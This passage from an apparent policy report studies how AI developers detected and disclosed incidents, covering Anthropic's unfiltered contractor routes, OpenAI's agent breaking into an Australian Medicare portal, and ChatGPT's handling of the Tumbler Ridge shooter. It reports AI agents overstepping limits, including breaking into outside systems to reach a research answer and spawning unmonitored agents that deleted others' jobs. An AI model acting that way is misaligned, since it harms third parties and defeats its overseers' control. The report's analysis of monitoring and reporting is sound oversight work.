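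This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. That person could best have hidden misuse in red-teaming work, where everyone asks for forbidden material. Finding 30 clean transcripts out of 378 doesn't rule out a few dozen bad ones. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise a dangerous conversation from the user's messages alone.

The seriousness of the gap depends partly on the models involved, and it opened with models from 2025. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Anthropic's statement that models such as Claude Opus 4 were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is only partly reassuring, because the safeguards on those models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.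 Anthropic added that it could not give the same assurance about its current models, so a similar gap today would be more dangerous.

### The outside tip

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a second problem on the same platforms. The company found that several workers at its outside vendors had exploited a security flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the blocking biological filters.

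Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons. He was more worried about distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers and may reproduce its dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

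Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond once it knew, but detection took up to several weeks and could have taken longer without the tip. The Next Web's account is less clear about how Anthropic discovered the missing filters. The filter gap ended in the month the tip arrived, so investigating one problem may have exposed the other, but this is a guess.

### Why a working filter can leave a gap

Coverage is a separate matter from how well a safeguard works where it runs. Suppose people can reach a model by several routes. Write *w* for a route's share of all use and *c* for the share of harmful requests that the filter catches on that route. If harmful requests are spread across the routes in the same way as ordinary ones, the filter catches

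*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

of them overall. With 99% of use on the main product, where the filter catches 95% of harmful requests, and 1% on a side route with no filter, the total is about 94%. A company could reasonably be pleased with that. But someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the easiest route, and for that person the figure that matters is the lowest *c* among the routes they can reach, which here is zero. However often the company tests the filter on its main product, it learns only about *c* for that product.

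Side routes are common because a developer's own work requires them. Contractors need to see raw answers, staff build tools on the model, and testers switch off safeguards to measure what it can do. Monitoring of staff use also varies greatly between routes. Anthropic's main automated review of internal use looks for misbehaviour by the model, such as deception or sabotage, and not for biological misuse by people. Mowshowitz's summary gives these rates, where a "scaffold" is the software that lets a model use tools and act on its own:

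| Type of internal use | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from the most common scaffolds, for most staff | All |
| Exchanges in which a coding tool might do something with a large effect | 25% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Any traffic at all | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

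Some use fell outside the review altogether. In one case, an employee whose use Anthropic did not monitor gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only after an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of such clusters.

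Test systems caused a similar problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and missed one of four incidents. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search had left out a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

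A company can therefore make a sincere but wrong statement about its safeguards, because it calculates coverage from the routes it knows about. If it knows of four routes and filters all four, it will report full coverage even if there is a fifth that nobody listed. Staff could check every item behind the statement and find no error. Anthropic's explanation of its February rating fits this pattern, since it had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

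### Matching access routes against filters

To list every route, the company should use records that the safeguards team does not keep: vendor contracts, the accounts and credentials of vendors' workers, and computing records for each answer the model produces. It can then count the exchanges on each route and compare those counts with the filter's log. Wherever they differ, someone should be able to produce an exemption that gives the reason, who approved it, when it ends and whatever protection replaces the filter.

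The figures below are invented, except that 12 million is roughly the monthly average on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

| Route | Exchanges served in a month | Exchanges in the filter's log | Exemption on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat product | 900 million | 900 million | None needed |
| Business customers | 600 million | 600 million | None needed |
| Staff tools | 40 million | 40 million | None needed |
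| Test accounts | 3 million | 0 | Approved for vetted testers until June |
| Contractor platforms | 12 million | 0 | None |

Overall coverage in this example is 99%, which would look excellent in a summary. But the comparison by route shows 15 million exchanges without a filter, and the exemption explains only 3 million of them. The company could have found the remaining gap of 12 million after the first month. It could not have found the gap from the filter's log alone, because a route with no filter produces no alerts, just like a route with no misuse.

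Anthropic's 2024 plans included an inventory of the software components used in development and deployment. Such a list would show that the company had a biological filter, but not which traffic passed through it.

Matching routes would not catch everything. In the second incident the contractors exceeded their permissions, so it would have been useful to compare the models assigned to each worker with the models that worker used. A filter can also be present but not work, so an auditor would need to test the filters directly as well. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that it misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, and that nobody noticed for several generations of models.

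### Self-correction, or a statement nobody could check

The disclosure can be read as evidence that self-correction worked. Anthropic closed the gap, searched eleven months of conversations, lowered its own earlier verdict and published the details. It also warned that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Anthropic said it published partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz's opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them.

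The other reading is that for six months the public had an incorrect safety rating that nobody outside Anthropic could test. METR reviewed parts of both reports, but not the chapters on biological weapons. METR (2026) examined the February section on automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they could not have found a platform that it left out. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, has been able to request an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so by August. Anthropic also advertises an accredited certificate for its AI management system, but such a certificate does not replace checking each route.

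These readings are compatible, because the first concerns Anthropic's honesty about the problems it finds and the second concerns its ability to find them. The evidence is fairly good on honesty and worse on detection. The missing filters went uncorrected for eleven months, and a tip revealed the contractors' misuse of models. In the separate case of the cybersecurity tests, the office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office found nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught those incidents.

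## The Australian Medicare portal: late discovery and late notice

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public Australian government website with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the government. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and Services Australia is the agency responsible for it.

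This was an internal deployment of an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The model ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products. Services Australia could have spotted the intrusion in its own systems, but learned of it only from OpenAI.

### What the model did

OpenAI gave its account in a statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson (2026) reproduced much of it in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The company trains its models on research questions that they should be able to answer from published statistics. The question here was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. It discovered a way to gain non-public access to the portal, then read technical information and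 source code, still looking for the figure. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he assumed the research was done for commercial reasons, but OpenAI said it was part of training and evaluation.

OpenAI and the government agree that the model did not reach anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described the portal as containing private information, while the government said it hosted aggregate data. The two descriptions may differ only in wording, since the model did retrieve some files that were not public.

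OpenAI's statements conflict on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its first email to Services Australia, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of this, but in its September statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or it may have meant different kinds of credential. The agency needed to know whether credentials had been accessed, because someone with a working credential can sometimes get back in after the original hole is closed.

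The same statement covered three other Australian bodies. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained configuration data and logs through a public mapping tool. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve aggregate survey results, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls but failed. A few days later, on 2 October, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at another government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

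OpenAI said that the events at the Institute were not serious enough to meet its criterion for disclosure. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had just tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An alert about that failure might have given staff a chance to stop the agent before it broke into the portal.

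### Where the time went

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, built a timeline from them. Some of the later dates below come from the Associated Press and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting.

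| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
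| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details; OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Several news reports date the intrusion to 18 June, because it was still that day in the United States. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the detection delay may have been a little under 54 days and the notification delay a little over 29. The total of 83 days does not depend on the exact detection date.

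OpenAI was solely responsible for the notification delay. It was also responsible for most of the detection delay, because it ran the agent and held the records of what the agent did. Services Australia shares some responsibility for the late detection, since the intrusion took place on its own server. Albanese said an inquiry would examine why the country's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

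The government then took nine days to get the news from OpenAI's email to the prime minister's office. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, but its staff did not notice the email on the day it arrived. They found it after 35 and a half hours, on a Friday afternoon, and began to validate the claim on Monday. They confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday, and the news reached the prime minister's office about four days later. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence, but the agency did not contact the company about this until 11 days after reading the offer.

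Albanese said the way OpenAI gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public, which was a reasonable place to report a website flaw but a poor way to tell a government that a company's AI agent had already used it. OpenAI also presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have led staff to treat the email as a routine tip, although the text explained what the model had done. Even so, OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office.

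### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. In its September statement, it conceded that this was wrong and that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He told the members that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised immediate notice in future, followed by regular updates, and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

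The company had opportunities to speak earlier. On 18 August, at least six days after its security team had recorded the Medicare incident, it announced stricter monitoring of its unreleased models. The Star's *OpenAI makes AI safety changes in wake of Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the changes included a goal of alerting safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles, who later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. If he did not, the security team had known for weeks without the information reaching the person best placed to pass it on.

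OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff to review it urgently. That is plausible for an agent that repeatedly tries to get past access controls. Someone could test the claim by running the June records through the present system and seeing when the first alert appears. The company has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. This should prevent more intrusions than faster alerts would.

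### The Australian government's response

Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government set up a task force and, in September, commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other bodies. These included Services Australia, which had taken 11 days to answer OpenAI's offer, so the agency helped to review its own handling of the case.

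On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It first published them without the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. The review also led to options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would presumably make a company liable for not stopping certain acts by its AI systems. The full report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, also has chapters on how agencies escalate incidents and share information with each other.

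The government plans to set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that there would be "significant penalties". Legislation is due in 2027. Its effect on cases like this one will depend on whether it covers only reporting known incidents or also searching for unknown ones.

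### Discovery by looking back

OpenAI found the intrusion during a review prompted by a different one. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. The 54 days are therefore a poor measure of how quickly OpenAI's ordinary monitoring worked in June, although that monitoring did not catch this agent. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened in October, the Medicare incident might have stayed undiscovered until then or later. Kwon said that the company was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025. If the review had found an incident from the start of that period on the day he spoke, the detection delay would have been about eleven months.

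Anthropic also began to look for intrusions only after another failure came to light, in this case OpenAI's. In July it revealed that its models had broken into the systems of at least three organisations, which it has not named. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That promise covers only the time between finding an intrusion and reporting it, so it would not have helped an organisation whose intrusion was in the transcripts that Anthropic's first search left out.

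In other cases from 2026, the evidence was split differently between the parties. Anthropic was the source of a false tip to Philadelphia police and of 20 visa applications. An authority that receives a tip or a form has it immediately but may not know that an AI model wrote it. Only the developer's records can show that, so if they aren't checked promptly, officials keep working on something false. Google's Gemini was involved in intrusions during a test by an outside laboratory. In such a test, the laboratory may see the problem first and have to tell the developer. The two must then agree on which of them warns the victim, because if each assumes the other has done it, the victim won't be warned.

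Letters from members of the US Congress about such incidents asked whether network logs were collected and who reviewed them. Both questions are useful because missing logs and unread logs call for different remedies. Without network logs, a company cannot later determine which outside systems its agents contacted. If it has logs but nobody reads them, it can still reconstruct what happened, but only once it has a reason to look. OpenAI was in the second position, since its records let it work out in August what its agent had done in June, name the affected page and describe the files. No person or program had examined those records at the time.

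### What a deadline would have changed

A reporting deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident. Suppose, for illustration, that Australia had required notice within three days of discovery. Suppose also that faster monitoring would have alerted OpenAI's staff to the intrusion within a day, which is slower than the company's goal of 30 minutes.

| Situation | Detection delay | Notification delay | Total |
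|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 days | 29 days | 83 days |
| Three-day deadline only | 54 days | 3 days | 57 days |
| Faster monitoring only | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |
| Both | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |

With the deadline alone, Australia would still have been uninformed for eight weeks, even though OpenAI would have complied fully with the law and could have reported a notification delay of only three days. Faster monitoring alone would have helped more, even if OpenAI had then taken just as long to notify Australia.

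A strict deadline may even delay detection, since a duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. OpenAI's review of past tests was voluntary, as far as the public record shows, and it led to a series of apologies by the company and a possible criminal investigation, so another developer might conclude that it is better not to start such a review.

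The time limit for notice could instead run from the incident itself. That would give companies a reason to look early, but it would be harsh on one that had monitored well and still missed something subtle. A company that discovered an incident on day 60, under a 30-day limit, would also already be in breach and might keep quiet. It would be better to require companies to review the records of each run within a fixed time, say a week, and then give them three days to notify the victim. The victim would then learn within ten days about anything the review caught, and the timestamps on the logs would show whether the company had met both limits.

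"Discovery" also needs a definition, since it could mean the first automated alert, the point when a staff member records the incident, or the end of the investigation. OpenAI's notification delay was at least 29 days by the second definition but close to zero by the third, because the company sent its email when it thought it had a full account. A law that let companies use the third definition would not reduce this delay.

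### Early and partial, or late and complete

A company can have sensible reasons to wait before giving notice. Its first reading of the logs may be wrong, and the recipient would then spend days looking for an intrusion that never happened. OpenAI was searching an enormous number of runs, and many weak warnings would have made it harder for agencies to notice the serious ones. A company may also fear that prosecutors will use a hasty admission against it.

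Waiting puts others at risk, however. The vulnerability in the portal still worked on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it, so anyone else who found it could have used it too. A short message in August naming the portal and describing the flaw would have allowed Services Australia to fix it while OpenAI continued to investigate.

An invented calculation gives a rough idea of how certain a company should be before it sends a warning. Let *p* be the chance that the intrusion is real. Each day without a warning costs the victim 1 if it is real, and a false alarm costs 10 in wasted work. Waiting *T* days for a complete answer costs *pT* on average, while an immediate warning costs 10(1 − *p*). The warning is cheaper when

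*p* > 10 / (10 + *T*).

If the investigation will take 29 days, the company should warn the victim as soon as it thinks the intrusion is more than about 26% likely to be real. If it will take two days, the threshold is 83%. Checking first is therefore reasonable when it takes a day or two, but not when it takes a month. The calculation leaves out that many false alarms would make people take the next warning less seriously, which would raise the threshold somewhat. But OpenAI's security team had written up this incident by 12 August, and its confidence was probably well above even that higher threshold.

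The account was still incomplete after the long wait. The email and the later statement were inconsistent about credentials, and the additional agency became known only in October. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September. Officials got much of the information they needed by talking to OpenAI, and they could have started those talks in August.

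Early notice does create a new difficulty, because the developer and the agency may want to announce the breach at different times. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The company and the agency can agree on timing in their first call. For that call to happen, the developer needs a named contact who answers outside office hours, and the agency needs a rule for passing urgent reports upwards. Three days after 12 August was a Saturday, and an email sent to the same inbox that day could easily have gone unread until Monday.

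## ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: an account banned but not reported to police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, over conversations about gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

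OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT, a public product, so it held the conversations and could act on them without asking anyone. Its monitoring caught the first account months before the attack, and staff discussed whether to warn the police. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until weeks afterwards.

### From flag to ban

OpenAI described its process in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police.

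| Step | What it decides | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Which accounts a person should examine | The system flagged the account for possible "furtherance of violent activities" |
| Human review | Whether the user broke the rules, and how serious the danger is | Reviewers found a violation |
| Account action | Whether to restrict or close the account | OpenAI banned it |
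| Referral | Whether to give the case to the police | OpenAI considered this and decided against it |

A ban needs less evidence than a referral to police because the user loses little more than access to a chatbot. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the person writes, unless they return and the company recognises them.

OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account only after the shooting. RCMP spokesman Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed this in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

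### The second account

The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary acknowledged that it had missed her. After her name became public, the company found a second account and passed it to the police.

OpenAI's defence in court suggests that the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT contained many warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives the company's count of over 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI also said that she complained about updates from autumn 2025, months after it had closed her first account, so at least some of these exchanges probably took place on a later one. Staff will not learn of a pattern of refusals unless the system counts them and raises an alert.

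An amended complaint of 8 December alleges that ChatGPT continued to engage with her violent planning, and that the last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing" (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). If these unproven allegations are true, the automated screening failed along with the search for returning users, because a conversation with that title should have been flagged whoever the user was.

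### The threshold for telling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers did not find this in the first account. The word "imminent" probably excluded many cases like this one. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported the case to the police.

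OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible. A user may now meet them without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. OpenAI apparently did not make direct contacts a general practice, since it reported the Medicare intrusion to a public inbox in Australia more than six months later.

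The letter says OpenAI worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. If so, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the stricter criteria, and might have reported Van Rootselaar's to police in time. The letter does not mention such a review. When a company lowers its reporting threshold, some of its old cases will meet the new one, and the most serious of these are worth reviewing again.

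### Who made the decision

The victims' lawyers give a different account, in which OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The amended complaint says the recommendation failed twice.

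Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who later apologised in Sydney, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part. In its December motion, OpenAI also denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved and that it was protecting its valuation. Kwon's statement, as Bond quotes it, does not establish whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

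The evidence for the allegation is weak so far. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show. The claim that leaders overruled safety staff has somewhat more support. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province's lawsuit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

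The two accounts call for different remedies. If the reviewers applied the threshold and the case fell short, OpenAI needed a different threshold. If trained investigators found a credible threat and someone outside the process stopped the referral, a lower threshold would not have helped, because that person could still have stopped it.

### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

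The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September. It wants money for the recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

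On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that she rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as of guidance on making weapons. Ten months after the attack, outsiders could begin to judge what the reviewers had seen.

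A few days later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. As support, it says that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff. That is a reasonable point about warning victims, since nobody can warn a person they can't identify, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the police, who would mainly have needed the user's name.

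The court will hear the motion on 11 February 2027 and has not ruled on liability. If a ruling against OpenAI depended on staff having read the conversations, other companies would have a reason to read fewer user conversations, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, unless the law also required them to monitor with reasonable care.

### Canada's response

Solomon and three other ministers questioned OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February. The same day, two researchers at McGill University sent Solomon and a colleague a memo arguing that the meeting should not have been necessary. Owen and Hayes (2026) pointed out in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that no Canadian regulator knew OpenAI's threshold or had the power to examine it. They wrote that if Canada had a regulator for chatbots, the government would already have known how the company flagged dangerous content and handled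 referrals across borders.

On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create such a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, take emergency measures in a crisis and publish safety plans. The commission could audit them and impose penalties. The government's summary does not mention a duty to report dangerous users to the police, so the bill's effect on a case like this one would depend on what the "emergency measures" include. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told CKOM that the bill was an important first step but that its effectiveness depended on the details. By the summer the bill had reached second reading in the House of Commons, but members had not yet debated it (Parliament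 of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026)).

### Whether to refer more users

The argument for a lower threshold is that a referral in June 2025 would have given the RCMP a name, a set of violent conversations, and months to act on them before eight people died. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but without a referral they had no chance to use what OpenAI knew. OpenAI has also said it would refer the same account today, which makes its earlier threshold hard to defend. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

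The main practical objection is the number of false alarms. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of them will ever attack anyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 user in 1,000,000 is dangerous, and that an automated screen catches 99% of dangerous users while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Write *b* for the share of users who are dangerous, *s* for the share of them that the screen catches and *f* for the share of harmless users it flags. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

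*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. This screen is far more accurate than any real one is likely to be, yet a company that sent every flag to the police would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

Human review improves these odds, and the dispute is about how strict it should be. The table continues the example with 500 million users. Strict reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous users they see and 1% of the harmless ones, while looser reviewers refer 98% and 10%.

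| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 499,999,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 495 | 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Referred after strict review | 446 | 5,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Referred after looser review | 485 | 50,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Under looser review, the police would receive reports on 39 more dangerous people and 45,000 more harmless ones, or more than 1,100 harmless people for each additional dangerous one. The police would also have less time for each case, so they might miss some of the 446 dangerous people who would have been reported under strict review.

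This is a strong argument against reporting every flag automatically. It is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case if the plaintiffs' account is correct, because investigators would already have read the conversations and picked this user out from the false alarms. The calculation also counts every report of someone who will not attack as a mistake, although some of these people may be in serious trouble and benefit from a visit.

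However, a false alarm can do harm. OpenAI said it was cautious because "over-enforcement" could hurt young people, for example if officers appeared at their door without warning. Owen and Hayes called this "not entirely unreasonable". The harm from a false alarm depends partly on whether the referral goes to armed officers or to a unit that works with mental health staff.

Privacy would remain an objection even if the screen never made a mistake. OpenAI already scans conversations for its own purposes, but Owen and Hayes warn that a legal duty to report would make companies watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which limits searches by the state. They add that reporting happens only when harm is already close, and they prefer rules on how companies design chatbots and assess their risks.

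People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could send the police. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts who stays silent will not get a suggestion to seek help, and the company will lose the chance to notice them. This effect is hard to measure because people who never start a conversation leave no record. The more than 500 suggestions of professional help did not prevent this attack, though they may work better for less determined users.

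### What an audit could check

An auditor could use the case file to settle much of the argument over who decided not to report the account to police. The file should contain the reporting threshold in force in June 2025, what the reviewers read and recommended, who made the final decision, and why. If someone reversed a recommendation, the auditor could check whether the written procedure gave that person the authority to do so. A missing reason would be an audit finding, because without it nobody could tell whether the company had followed its rule.

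An auditor cannot judge consistency from one file, but could test a sample of escalation decisions to see whether OpenAI treated similar users alike. If two reviewers read the same 100 cases and each refers 10 to the police, but only 2 of those are the same, the written threshold has little effect and referral depends mostly on who reads the conversation. The auditor could also ask how many banned users OpenAI caught returning, and whether it reopened old cases after loosening its criteria.

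An auditor could not decide where the threshold should be. The auditor could report how many people the company refers, how many of those cases the police considered serious, and how both numbers would change under a looser rule. But those figures do not determine whether finding one more dangerous person justifies sending the police to 1,100 harmless ones. Owen and Hayes argue that a company should not make that choice alone, and a legislature or a regulator answerable to it is better placed to make it. Until one sets a threshold, an auditor can only hold OpenAI to its own, and the company could have passed such an audit in June 2025 without telling the police anything.

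## Cruise's robotaxi crash: an incomplete report to regulators

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, told the federal road-safety agency about the collision the next day but left out the dragging. A federal order set out which crashes Cruise had to report, how fast and in what detail, whereas OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the Tumbler Ridge user. Cruise both developed the driving system and deployed it on public streets.

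### What Cruise knew and what it reported

A human driver hit the woman first and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided her. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car pulled forward with the woman stuck underneath, according to Luu's notes on the later investigation.

By the next morning Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Its employees met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by videoconference and described the accident without mentioning the dragging. They then tried to play the video, but according to the Justice Department, technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its first written report. The form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash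 details", but Cruise omitted the dragging from both this report and its ten-day report. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

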